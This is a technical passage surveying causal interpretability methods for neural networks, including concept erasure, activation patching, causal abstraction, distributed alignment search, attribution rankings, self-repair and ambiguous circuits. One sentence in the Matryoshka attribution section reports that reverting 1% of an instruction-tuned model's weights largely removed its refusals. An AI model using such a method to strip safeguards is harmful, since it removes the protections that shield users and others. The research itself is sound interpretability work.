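Erasing a single concept, like erasing a single pixel, may not change the prediction because others compensate for its absence. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, look for minimal sets of concepts instead. A set is sufficient if the network keeps its prediction when all other concepts are erased from the activations. A set is contrastive if erasing it changes the prediction, which makes it similar to an actual cause with erasure as the only permitted change.

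Canizales and colleagues take their concepts from a list of 150 to 300 words. They use CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in the same space, to turn each word into a direction. They then learn a linear map between CLIP's activations and those of the network to be explained. Each direction therefore has a name from the start, unlike features learned without labels.

With 300 concepts there are 2³⁰⁰ possible sets, so the researchers assume that restoring an erased concept never moves the network away from its original prediction. Under this assumption, they can check whether a set is sufficient by running the network once. They present evidence that the assumption holds for their networks, but it does not hold in general. In an experiment by Kelly and Chockler, restoring a few pixels of a ladybug photograph changed the label.

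The researchers applied the method to five image classifiers, using one group of correctly classified images and one group of misclassified images for each. Some images had very many explanations. For car images that a ResNet18 network classified correctly, one search algorithm found about 1,600 contrastive sets per image with the researchers' own erasure method, 167 with LEACE, and 56 with SPLiCE. The number of explanations thus depended heavily on how the researchers removed a concept.

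The erasure methods also differ in what they keep. The researchers' own method removes the directions of the erased words and keeps everything that no listed word describes, whereas SPLiCE builds new activations from the listed concepts alone. For some photographs of ships, the concept "harbor" was sufficient by itself, which is hard to interpret if the activations still contain information about the ship that no listed word captures.

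Many explanations recurred across images, so ten or fewer usually covered a whole group, and sets of one or two concepts covered more images than larger ones. Some of the most common sets were odd. For satellite images of annual crops, "fairy" and "coal" were each among the top explanations, and one for ships combined "boat", "wreck" and "sea" with "sausage". The network may rely on something irrelevant, or CLIP's direction for "sausage" may respond to a shape unrelated to sausages. Erasing the direction doesn't show which of these is happening.

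### Networks that must use concepts

Another approach is to build a network in which the concepts are variables. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) freezes a trained network and replaces its last step. A new component converts the frozen network's activations into one vector Mⱼ per concept. The vector's length represents whether the concept is present, and its direction represents how it is present. A second new component, h, computes the output from these vectors alone, so setting a concept is as simple as setting a neuron.

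Training also includes three causal conditions:

- Necessity: replacing the vector of an absent concept with one for a present concept should not change the output.
- Sufficiency: the separate contributions of the present concepts, h(Mⱼ alone) − h(0), should add up to the correct output when added to h(0), the output with all vectors at zero.
- Independence: the separate contributions of all concepts should add up to their joint contribution.

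In the first test, the network controlled an aircraft following another and used two pairs of opposite concepts, such as climb and dive. Rountree and colleagues compared situations that differed in one concept, swapped the vectors between them, and measured how far each vector moved the output. Concepts that were present accounted for 94.5% of the effect, compared with 88.1% without the causal conditions. In an earlier design with one number per concept, the concepts present accounted for only 50%, the share expected if the effect were spread evenly over all four concepts. That design still recognized the concepts with at least 91% accuracy.

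In a car-racing game, the figures were 89.8% with the causal conditions, 87.5% without them and 33.1% for the earlier design. Most of the improvement therefore came from the architecture. However, the new network's steering and braking deviated much more from the original's, with a mean squared error of 0.042 instead of 0.0015, although both could complete the track. For a classifier of 200 bird species with 112 concepts, the new architecture reached 91.3% without any causal training, compared with 41.6% for a standard concept bottleneck model, which also predicts concepts first and then the species.

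The result depends on accurate labels. In a separate series of aircraft experiments, making 10% of the concept labels wrong reduced the share of the present concepts from 97.3% to 71.6%, while the accuracy of concept recognition hardly changed.

The necessity condition is also a questionable requirement for an explanation, because the absence of a concept can be a good reason for a decision. For example, an employer may reject an applicant who has no experience. A network that fully met the condition could never reject an applicant for this reason, because its answer would stay the same if the vector for experience switched from absent to present.

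Even under appropriate conditions, the explanation applies to the new network and not to the frozen one it replaces. Rountree and colleagues limit their claims to the effect of the concept vectors on the new network's output. If changing the vector for "yellow belly" changes the predicted species, we know that this vector matters. To find out whether the network would respond in the same way to a photograph of the same bird with a different belly, someone would still have to make that image and test it.

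## Intervening on the network's internal activations

Researchers can leave the original network as it is and change its activations partway through a run, instead of building a new network around named concepts. They usually do this by activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another and measures the change in output. They can do this without naming what the activation represents.

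### One patch, step by step

A language model splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a list of numbers for every token at every layer. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and small networks called MLPs process each token separately. The model then uses the last layer's numbers for the last token to compute a score for every possible next token.

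In the Eiffel Tower example from earlier, a researcher may want to know whether the layer 5 activation for "Tower" carries the information that leads to "Paris". The experiment has four steps:

1. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in" and save the layer 5 activation for the last token of "Colosseum".
2. Run it on "The Eiffel Tower is in" without changes and record the scores of "Paris" and "Rome".
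3. Run the Eiffel Tower prompt again, but at layer 5 overwrite the activation for "Tower" with the saved one. The remaining layers compute as usual.
4. Compare the scores of "Paris" and "Rome" in the two runs of the Eiffel Tower prompt.

Researchers often call the prompt that supplies the activation the source and the prompt that receives it the base. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser tool in which a user performs such a patch by dragging a cell from one prompt's grid of activations to the other's. In its example, the Colosseum prompt is the base. The model answers "Rome" before the patch and "Paris" after it receives the layer 20 activation for "Tower".

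The tool also applies the logit lens, which converts each activation directly into the words it most resembles. For the layer 20 activation, the closest word was "France", and "Paris" came third. This ranking is only an association, and someone who relied on it might have predicted the wrong answer. The patch shows what the later layers do with the activation in this prompt.

### The indirect effect

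Changing a prompt can affect the answer through many parts of the network at once. The indirect effect is the part of the change that passes through one chosen site. For a base x, a source x′ and a site H, it is

IE = Y(x | do(H = H(x′))) − Y(x),

where H(x′) is the activation that the source produces and Y is the output measure, such as the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome". The total effect of changing the whole prompt is Y(x′) − Y(x).

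In the small network from earlier, y = 3h₁ + h₂ with h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂), changing the input from (2, 1) to (2, 0) raises the output from 4 to 6, a total effect of +2. The source input (2, 0) gives h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 0. If we patch only h₁ into the run on (2, 1), the output is 7, so the indirect effect through h₁ is +3. If we patch only h₂, the output is 3, so the indirect effect through h₂ is −1. Setting x₂ to 0 raised the output because the increase through h₁ was larger than the decrease through h₂.

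In this network, the two indirect effects add up to the total effect because the output is a weighted sum of the neurons, but in most networks they don't have to.

### What the measured effect depends on

A patch can only reveal components that respond to a difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, show this with three ways of changing a prompt about the Colosseum:

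| Change to the prompt | What patching can locate |
|---|---|
| English to Italian | where the model stores the language |
| The Colosseum to the Louvre | where it handles the landmark and recalls facts about it |
| "in the city of" to "in the country of" | where it selects which fact to recall |

Patching activations between a prompt about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden will not find components that recognize political leaders in general, because those components behave the same way in both runs. A component with no measured effect may therefore still be essential to the answer.

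The measured effect of an intervention also depends on the choice of output measure. Suppose a patch reduces the lead of "Paris" over "Rome" from 4 points to 1. The difference in scores falls by three quarters, while the probability of "Paris", if these were the only two options, falls from 98% to 73%. A researcher who counts only changed answers would report no effect, because "Paris" is still ahead. A single word can also be too narrow a measure. To find out whether a model was reading an idiom figuratively or literally, *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (2025) added up the probabilities of a set of words for each reading and measured how an intervention changed the two sums.

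The effect of a patch depends on its site because of the network's design. Replacing the activations of the landmark's name before the first layer is the same as writing another landmark in the prompt. Replacing the last token's activation after the last layer always produces the source's answer, since the output depends on nothing else. Neither result is evidence of how the model recalls a city. At the last layer, patching the landmark's own token has no effect, because it can no longer influence later tokens. A single large effect is therefore weak evidence that a site does something special, so researchers usually repeat the patch across layers and tokens to see where the effect appears and disappears.

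Researchers can also patch something smaller than a full activation, such as the output of one attention head. But an ordinary patch to head A affects everything after it, so it can't show whether A influences the answer directly or only through a later head B. Path patching separates these routes by sending the altered value only to B, while every other component receives the original.

### Breaking an answer and restoring it

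Noising patches activations from a changed prompt into the original run to see which ones break the answer. Denoising patches in the opposite direction to see which activations restore the answer. The two tests can identify different components.

The reason is the difference between causes and sufficient sets, described in the section on minimal causes. If the answer requires both of two components, disturbing either one changes the answer, but restoring only one in the changed run doesn't recover it. If either component is enough, disturbing only one leaves the answer unchanged, but restoring either one in the changed run recovers it. Similar redundancy occurs in real models, where other components may compensate for one that a researcher has disabled.

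Whether restoring an activation recovers the answer also depends on how late in the network that activation is. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the second layer responds to the combination. Restoring only the neuron brings back "Prize" because its saved value already reflects the head's output, so the result doesn't show that the head is unnecessary.

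### Zero, average and swapped activations

Before patching between prompts became common, researchers often replaced activations with zeros, and many still do. Heimersheim and Nanda consider replacing them with their average over a dataset slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for an activation. Both methods remove everything the activation carries, including the language of the prompt and the fact that it is a sentence, so they are useful for testing whether a component matters at all. Patching in an activation from another prompt lets researchers test one difference between the prompts while keeping whatever they share.

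Replacing an internal value with its average can also put the network in a state that no prompt produces. Suppose an internal value h is −1 for half of all prompts and +1 for the other half, and the next layer computes max(0, h) + max(0, −h). The result is 1 for every prompt, but replacing h with its average, 0, changes the result to 0. A researcher who did this would conclude that the output depends on h. Swapping h between prompts would instead show no effect, which is correct for every prompt the network receives.

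Another option is to add random noise to the input, then restore activations one by one. Heimersheim and Nanda advise against this because it can fail without warning. If the noise were slightly weaker than in the best-known study of this kind, a model could still answer correctly.

Swapping in an activation from another run usually disturbs the network less than using zeros or averages, but it may still put the network in a state that no prompt would produce. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, the Colosseum activation at layer 5 and the Eiffel Tower activations around it each come from a real run, but there may be no prompt that produces them together.

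### Whether an effect holds after another change

Researchers often combine the results of many single patches to describe a circuit, a group of components that together perform a task. This assumes that a component's effect stays the same when other components change. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows why patching one site at a time cannot test this assumption.

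Take a head A that feeds a head B, and let a and b be the changes in their outputs. When B is free to respond, it copies the change in A, so b = a. Now compare two possible mechanisms for the final score:

- y = a + b
- y = a + b + a(b − a)

The extra term disappears if we patch only B, because a is 0, and if we patch only A, because b equals a. The two mechanisms therefore agree in every experiment on a single site. But if we patch both sites, setting a to 1 and b to 2, the first mechanism gives 3 and the second gives 4.

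Kadu and colleagues propose a test with four runs. Let Y(u, v) be the output when we force A to u and B to v, with 0 for the normal value. Then

T(u, v) = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)

is zero if B has the same effect whether or not A has changed. In the example, T(1, 2) is 0 for the first mechanism and 2 for the second.

They ran the test on a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model answers "Mary". In the published account of the circuit, heads called Name Movers write the name that has appeared only once, and heads called S-Inhibition heads steer the Name Movers' attention away from the name that occurs twice. In a typical run, changing an S-Inhibition head altered a Name Mover's effect by only 2.62% of its usual size, although the largest deviation within a run was typically 17.4%.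 On 24 new prompts, the deviations stayed within limits they had set in advance.

This result supports adding up effects, but the test covers only part of the circuit. The researchers set the Name Mover's output to chosen values, so they did not measure whether the S-Inhibition head changes that output, which is the S-Inhibition head's supposed function. They also could not tell whether the deviations were larger than those for unrelated heads, because most of the unrelated heads' deviations were too close to rounding error.

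### Testing a proposed algorithm

A patch shows that an activation matters, but not what it represents. To test a claim about what it represents, a researcher can use causal abstraction. This involves writing down an algorithm that the network might be using and choosing an alignment, which assigns each variable of the algorithm to some part of the network's activations. The researcher then checks whether changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding activations in the network.

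The Stanford AI Lab explains the idea with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network first computes S = x₁ + x₂, stores S in a particular internal neuron, and then adds x₃. For the base input (1, 3, 5), this algorithm gives S = 4 and an output of 9. For the source input (4, 5, 6), it gives S = 9 and an output of 15. If we take S from the source and x₃ from the base, the algorithm returns 9 + 5 = 14.

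We then do the same in the network. We save the neuron's activation for (4, 5, 6), run the network on (1, 3, 5), insert the saved activation and read the output. This is activation patching with a prediction attached, and researchers call it an interchange intervention. An output of 14 supports the hypothesis. Other contents of the neuron would lead to other outputs:

| What the neuron carries | Output after the swap |
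|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 9 + 5 = 14 |
| x₁ | 4 + 3 + 5 = 12 |
| x₂ | 1 + 5 + 5 = 11 |
| x₂ + x₃ | 1 + 11 = 12 |
| nothing that affects the output | 9 |

An output of 12 would be consistent with two explanations, so one pair of inputs is not always enough. In a larger network, even an output of 14 is ambiguous. If the swapped part held x₁ and x₂ separately and a later layer added them, the swap would also produce 14, although the network had not yet computed S at that point.

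Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, state the general condition. Let N be the network, A the algorithm, and τ the translation from states of the network to values in the algorithm. Then A is a causal abstraction of N if, for every input x and every intervention I ← i,

τ(N with I ← i, run on x) = A with τ(I ← i), run on τ(x).

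Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm. Large networks rarely meet this condition exactly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of tested swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm. A network can solve its task perfectly and still have low interchange intervention accuracy, because it may use a different algorithm.

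### Learning which subspace to swap

The number of possible alignments is enormous, and the right one may not correspond to any set of neurons. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that outputs "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. To two decimal places, it computes

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂, h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂, o = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8,

and returns "true" if o is positive. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. If h₁ held the first input, copying it from the source should make the output true. In fact h₁ rises from −0.34 to 0.60, o becomes 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, and the output stays false.

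The network does represent the two inputs separately, but along directions tilted by 20 degrees. If we rotate (h₁, h₂) back by 20 degrees, the new coordinates are exactly x₁ and x₂. Replacing the first coordinate with its source value and rotating forward gives h₁ = 0.60, h₂ = 1.28 and o = 0.08, so the output is true, as the algorithm predicts.

Distributed alignment search learns such a rotation from data. Let h(b) and h(s) be the activations for a base b and a source s. Let R be a rotation, and let P keep the first k rotated coordinates and set the others to zero. The patched activation is

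h* = Rᵀ[(I − P) R h(b) + P R h(s)],

where I leaves all coordinates unchanged and Rᵀ undoes the rotation. The search adjusts R to minimize

Σ −log p(a(b, s) | b, do(H = h*)),

where a(b, s) is the answer that the algorithm gives after the corresponding swap, and the sum runs over pairs of inputs. The objective is small when the network assigns a high probability to the algorithm's answers. The network's weights don't change. For an algorithm with several variables, the search learns one rotation and gives each variable its own coordinates.

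Geiger and colleagues first tested the method on a network that receives four objects and decides whether (w = x) = (y = z). For example, the answer is "true" for A, A, B, B and also for A, B, C, D. They proposed that the network computes the two inner comparisons and then compares the results. The best learned alignment reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy, while an exhaustive search over groups of neighboring neurons reached at most 60%. When they proposed instead that the network stores the identity of the first object, accuracy was about 50%, which is chance. These figures come from the same pairs that trained the rotation and are the best of three runs, so they may be somewhat optimistic.

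In the second test, a BERT model judged whether one sentence implies another, such as "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" and "A man is talking to someone in a car". Geiger and colleagues again found a perfect alignment, with an algorithm that has one variable for negation and one for whether the first word implies the second. But when they searched further, they could divide the second variable's subspace into two parts, one for each word, with an accuracy of up to 98%. BERT was storing the two words there rather than the relation between them. The perfect score alone did not reveal this ambiguity, which the adding network also has.

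Geiger and colleagues also applied the search to untrained networks that gave correct answers only half the time. Interchange intervention accuracy stayed at chance in small networks but rose above it when the hidden layer was far larger than the input. They take the experiment as evidence that the search cannot create new behavior from random structure. The result for small networks supports this, but the result for large ones shows that a flexible search through enough random directions can find some that move the output as desired, even though the network has learned no algorithm. High scores are more convincing if they hold on new inputs and clearly exceed those for an untrained network of the same size. A learned subspace can also affect the output through a pathway that the network normally doesn't use.

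### Cost and learned attribution

Patching n components one at a time takes n runs for each pair of prompts, and patching every combination takes 2ⁿ. A faster approximation estimates the effect of patching a component by multiplying the difference between its activations on the two prompts by the output's sensitivity to that activation. One forward and one backward pass give the sensitivities for all components, but the estimate is accurate only if the output changes roughly linearly between the two activations.

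Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, learn a ranking of components instead. Every component i starts with a score qᵢ of zero. In each training step, the method draws a pair of prompts and a random number k of components to keep, and computes a weight for each component:

αᵢ = σ(qᵢ + c), with c chosen so that Σ αᵢ = k.

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Each component outputs αᵢ times the value it computes in this run plus (1 − αᵢ) times its value on the source prompt. The method measures how strongly the network still favors the base prompt's answer and adjusts the scores to increase this. Because k varies, the method produces a single ranking in which each smaller set of important components is contained in the larger ones.

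They tested the ranking on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has 12 combinations of a task and a model, with models up to Llama 3.1 8B. The test keeps the k highest-ranked components and swaps all the others with their values from the source prompt. If D(k) is the lead of the base answer over the source answer, the recovered share is

F(k) = (D(k) − D(0)) / (D(all) − D(0)).

The recovery score is this share averaged over different fractions of components kept. Compactness is the average share of cases in which the base answer still wins, with more weight on small sets of components.

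| Method | Recovery score | Compactness | Passes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka attribution | 2.06 | 0.48 | 500 backward |
| Expected Gradients | 1.31 | 0.46 | 100 to 1,000 backward |
| One patch at a time, breaking the answer | 1.15 | 0.41 | 63,000 to 144,000 forward |
| One patch at a time, restoring it | 0.28 | 0.06 | 63,000 to 144,000 forward |

These are averages over the benchmark's validation data. Expected Gradients measures sensitivity at random points between the two prompts. A random ranking has a recovery score of about 0.25, so patching to restore the answer was nearly useless here, probably because few components can restore an answer on their own.

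A recovery score above 1 means that the selected components, with everything else swapped, favor the base answer more strongly than the intact network does. A subset that behaved exactly like the whole network would score about 1. A method can therefore score higher by leaving out components that work against the answer, so 2.06 is a poor measure of how faithful the explanation is. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the score can far exceed 1 and introduced compactness partly for this reason. Their method has a small advantage over Expected Gradients on that measure.

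The results on the two measures differ more for connections between components. Matryoshka attribution scored 5.6 for recovery on the benchmark's secret test data, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. But its compactness on the validation data was 0.83, compared with 0.94 for Expected Gradients. A version trained more often on small sets nearly closed the gap in compactness.

The learned ranking also differed from the results of single patches for one head in the GPT-2 circuit for "Mary" and "John". Matryoshka attribution ranked the head highly, as the published analysis did, while patching one component at a time put it among the least important. The method scales to individual neurons, but its results there are sensitive to its settings. In arithmetic tasks for which earlier work had identified important neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, it ranked those neurons near the top with one value of an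 optimizer constant and no better than chance with the usual value.

Arora and colleagues also applied the method to weights. They found that restoring 1% of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's weights to their values from before instruction training largely removed the model's refusals while mostly preserving its general abilities.

### Results for one prompt and for many

Only some of these results are explanations of a single prediction. The methods also differ in how much a person has to provide.

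| Method | What a person supplies | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | a base, a source, a site and an output measure | one prompt, compared with one source |
| Interchange intervention accuracy | an algorithm, an alignment and many pairs of inputs | the average over those pairs |
| Distributed alignment search | an algorithm, a layer, the size of the subspace, and pairs labeled with the algorithm's answers | one subspace for all pairs |
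| Matryoshka attribution | a list of components and many pairs of prompts with their answers | one ranking for the whole dataset |

Activation patching doesn't require a hypothesis about the algorithm, but choosing the source prompt involves guessing which difference matters. Causal abstraction requires a complete hypothesis in advance, so it cannot reveal an algorithm that nobody has proposed. Matryoshka attribution needs no hypothesis, but its ranking doesn't show what any component does.

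A result averaged over many prompts can help explain one prediction if we repeat the intervention on that prompt. In the adding network, once we have learned a subspace for S, we can swap the value of S on the input (1, 3, 5) alone and check whether the output becomes 14. The result is exact for this input, but calling the subspace "S" still relies on all the other pairs, since a single swap is compatible with several meanings. A dataset-wide ranking of components needs the same check, because a component that matters for most prompts may have no effect on this one. Arora and colleagues suggest training a second network to predict a separate set of scores for each prompt, but they have not yet done so.

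## Causes that interventions miss and explanations they cannot tell apart

A component may have no measured effect on a prompt even though it helped produce the answer. Suppose two internal values A₁ and A₂ feed a third,

B = min(1, A₁ + A₂),

and both are 1 on the prompt we want to explain, so B is 1 as well. As with the two redundant inputs discussed under Shapley values, setting only A₁ or only A₂ to 0 leaves B at 1, while setting both to 0 lowers it to 0.

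Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when two or more causes were each enough to produce it. Mueller (2024) gives the example in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* of Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock would have shattered it, so the outcome depends on neither throw alone. The minimal cause under the Halpern-Pearl definition is the pair of throws.

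Mueller expects similar cases in neural networks because many neurons act at once and often have overlapping effects. One neuron might respond to geographical terms and another to political ones, and both might activate a third that predicts the names of countries. If the third neuron's response levels off at high values, removing only one of the first two makes little difference. But Mueller acknowledges that nobody had yet shown complete overdetermination in a large language model. The effects of several components usually add up, so removing one still has a measurable effect. In the example above, if A₁ and A₂ were 0.7 each, removing one would lower B from 1 to 0.7. The two individual effects would add up to 0.6, but removing both would lower B by 1.

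### Backups that act only when needed

A backup component is inactive while the main one works. If the formula for B stays the same but A₂ = 1 − A₁ on this prompt, then A₁ is 1, A₂ is 0 and B is 1 in the original run. Setting A₁ to 0 raises A₂ to 1, and A₂ takes over.

| Intervention | B with two simultaneous causes | B with a main component and a backup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Remove A₁ and let A₂ respond | 1 | 1 |
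| Remove A₁ and hold A₂ at its actual value | 1 | 0 |
| Remove A₂ | 1 | 1 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 |

Simple ablation, which removes one component at a time, misses the main component if the backup compensates fully, because removing A₁ then has a total effect of zero. The same happens in Mueller's own version of the rock story, where Suzy's rock arrives first but preventing her throw doesn't save the bottle, because Billy's rock then breaks it. Mueller writes that simple ablation would find the main component but not the backup, but this is true only if the compensation is incomplete.

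Holding the backup, A₂, at its actual value of 0 reveals the dependence. Under this contingency, A₁ is an actual cause by itself, and A₂ is not part of any minimal cause. McGrath and colleagues ask whether the component that acted or the ones that would have compensated should count as responsible, and they suggest that the theory of actual causes may help. Under that theory, the component that acted is the cause in this example. For two simultaneous causes, holding A₂ at its actual value doesn't reveal the dependence, because that value is 1.

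### Self-repair in a language model

McGrath and colleagues measured this kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter version of the language model Chinchilla, using 1,209 factual prompts, including one about which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they measured two effects on the score of the model's preferred next word. The total effect is the change in the score after replacing the layer's output and letting later layers respond. The direct effect is the change when all other components keep their original values. The model adds its layers' outputs together before computing word scores, so they could estimate the direct effect by converting one layer's output into scores.

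"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" reports that, for most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than its direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, because removing a layer should also disrupt later layers that use its output. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more. The paper calls this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads to replace those cut off.

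Late MLP layers reacted as well. They often lower the leading word's score in the intact model, but lower it less when an attention layer that promotes the word is removed. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two reactions together restored about 70% of the lost score. If one of these attention layers directly adds 10 points to a word's score, removing it lowers the score by only about 3 points, so a researcher who keeps only components with an effect of at least 5 points would discard it.

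At layer 23 of 32, the removed layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the size of the compensation. But almost all of this compensation came from MLP layers that suppressed the word less, so the figure is not evidence that other attention layers took over.

Earlier researchers had suggested that backups result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues found backups in a model trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for them. They speculate that training itself may occasionally break a component, which would favor networks that can cope with the loss.

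A component can have zero total effect and a large direct effect even without a backup. Suppose one component adds u to the output and another subtracts whatever the first adds. Removing the first changes nothing, but removing it while holding the second at its original value lowers the output by u, as in the backup case. We can distinguish the two cases by checking the second component in the original run, where it contributes 0 to the output if it is a backup and −u if it cancels the first.

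Direct effects can also be misleading on their own. Early layers in the Chinchilla model had large total effects but almost no direct ones, because they influence the answer through later layers. If we hold everything else fixed, these early layers seem irrelevant. We therefore need to hold only the backup component fixed, so we have to know which component that is.

### Why dependence may not pass along a chain

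C can depend on B, and B on A, without C depending on A. Mueller illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks and survives. Survival depends on ducking, and ducking depends on the boulder, but survival does not depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have survived without it.

Let A = 1 stand for the boulder, B = A for ducking, and C = 1 − A + B for survival. In the actual case all three are 1. If we set B to 0, C falls to 0. If we set A to 0 instead, B also becomes 0 and C stays at 1, because the direct harm from the boulder and the benefit from ducking disappear together.

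Mueller cites two conditions from Halpern that together guarantee that dependence passes along the chain. Each possible value of B must be produced by some value of A, and every path from A to C must go through B. He considers both unlikely for single neurons or attention heads, because each has many inputs and there are many routes around it. He suggests that the complete activation of a layer is an exception, since all information must pass through it, but this meets only the second condition. If a layer computes two numbers, with A affecting only the first and C using only the second, then C depends on the layer and the layer depends on A, but C does not depend on A.

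This matters for circuits, which often include only components that change the final output. In a published circuit for the small language model Pythia 70M, a unit in layer 3 helped continue numbered lists, for example by predicting "4" after "1", "2" and "3". The circuit included no earlier units leading to this one, so it did not show how the network recognized the sequence. Mueller repeated the analysis with that unit's activation as the outcome instead of the next word. He found a chain of units that responded first to particular numbers, then to lists of numbers in any order, and then to increasing sequences. He also found units for numbers in citations, which may reflect the test data more than the way the network counts. Including every local dependence would make the circuit very large and hard to interpret.

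### Searching for missed causes

Testing every combination of components would find overdetermined causes, but it takes too many runs. Even covering only the pairs of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads takes 10,296 tests per prompt. As a compromise, Mueller suggests a greedy search that builds a set by repeatedly adding the component with the largest additional effect. This would not reliably solve the example at the start of this section, because A₁ and A₂ both have zero effect at the first step, which leaves the search no basis for choosing either.

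He also recommends activating components in runs where they are inactive, which works like denoising and would find both A₁ and A₂. This takes only one run per component, but it finds components that can produce the output, whether or not they did so in the original run. It would therefore include a backup that was inactive on the prompt we want to explain.

More varied prompts can also help, because the geographical and political neurons may be redundant for questions about countries but have different effects on questions about mountains or elections. To develop better search methods, Mueller proposes using small networks with built-in overdetermination and backups, for which researchers know the correct answer.

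Mueller considers two objections. First, some researchers may accept missing a few components when there are so many to test. He replies that networks may store some types of information more redundantly than others, so a search could systematically miss the more redundant types. Second, others may object that causes in networks are a matter of degree, whereas a rock either breaks a bottle or does not. He replies that researchers usually include a component in a circuit only if its effect exceeds a threshold, which makes the result yes-or-no again. Reporting effects without a threshold avoids this problem, but redundancy can still reduce the measured effects.

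### When several explanations fit

Even if we find every component that matters, we may not know what each one computes. In the adding network described earlier, a swap that gives 14 does not show whether the network has already computed x₁ + x₂ or still stores the two numbers separately.

Joshi and colleagues use terms from statistics to describe such situations. An equivalence class is a set of hypotheses that we cannot tell apart using the available evidence. A quantity is identifiable up to an equivalence class if measuring it shows which class is correct, but not which hypothesis within it. They compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetized. Looking at the filings, weighing them or picking them up reveals no difference, but testing them with a magnet does. In the adding network, swapping smaller parts of the activation might distinguish the two hypotheses.

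How much we need to identify depends on the purpose. According to Joshi and colleagues, a description that mixes the underlying variables linearly is enough for classifying activations with a linear rule, but editing one piece of knowledge requires identifying each variable separately.

### Many circuits in one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations that fit networks small enough to search thoroughly. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1.

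Several logical formulas compute XOR. One checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then outputs 1 if the first check succeeds and the second fails. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then outputs 1 if either check succeeds. The two formulas always give the same output but reach it through different steps. For the input (1, 1), both checks succeed in the first formula and fail in the second.

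Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits by running each possible part of the network on its own, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate whose values matched its activations. Each circuit had 535.8 valid interpretations on average, or 45,543 in total across the 85 circuits.

They also started from two candidate formulas and searched for groups of neurons that matched the formulas' intermediate steps. Both formulas achieved perfect interchange intervention accuracy, and there were 159 ways to match them to the network, counting only matches that no other match extends.

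Larger networks had more explanations. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of ways to match a formula rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one such match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decrease was no longer significant beyond four gates.

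They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the final layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They could not search the earlier layers, but if those contain at least one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

These counts partly reflect how Méloux and colleagues define a circuit. They don't require a circuit to be minimal, so a circuit and the same circuit with one harmless extra connection count as two. A network can also contain several sufficient circuits without contradiction, just as an image can contain several sufficient sets of pixels. Incompatible formulas can also fit the same neurons, which is a greater problem because the tests then give no reason to prefer one account of the network's steps over another.

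An explanation arguably needn't be unique if it's used only to predict or control the network's behavior. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, which has different formulations that make identical predictions. But someone who wants to know which intermediate step led to a particular prediction needs more than a correct output. In their experiments, choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation. They acknowledge that large language models may differ from these small networks, but argue that researchers would have to demonstrate this.

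### Alignment maps that fit almost anything

Distributed alignment search uses a rotation to translate activations into the coordinates that it swaps. The general theory allows any reversible alignment map, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this makes it too permissive. With unrestricted maps, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it, under five assumptions:

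- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons in the right order to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The adding network shows why such a result is possible. Suppose the base input is (1, 3, 5) and the source input is (4, 5, 6), for which the algorithm predicts 14 after the swap. The swap creates a new combination of coordinates, which an unrestricted map can translate into any activation it hasn't already assigned, including one for which the network returns 14. It can do the same for every other pair of inputs. The map itself then computes what the algorithm predicts, so the match is not evidence of how the network adds.

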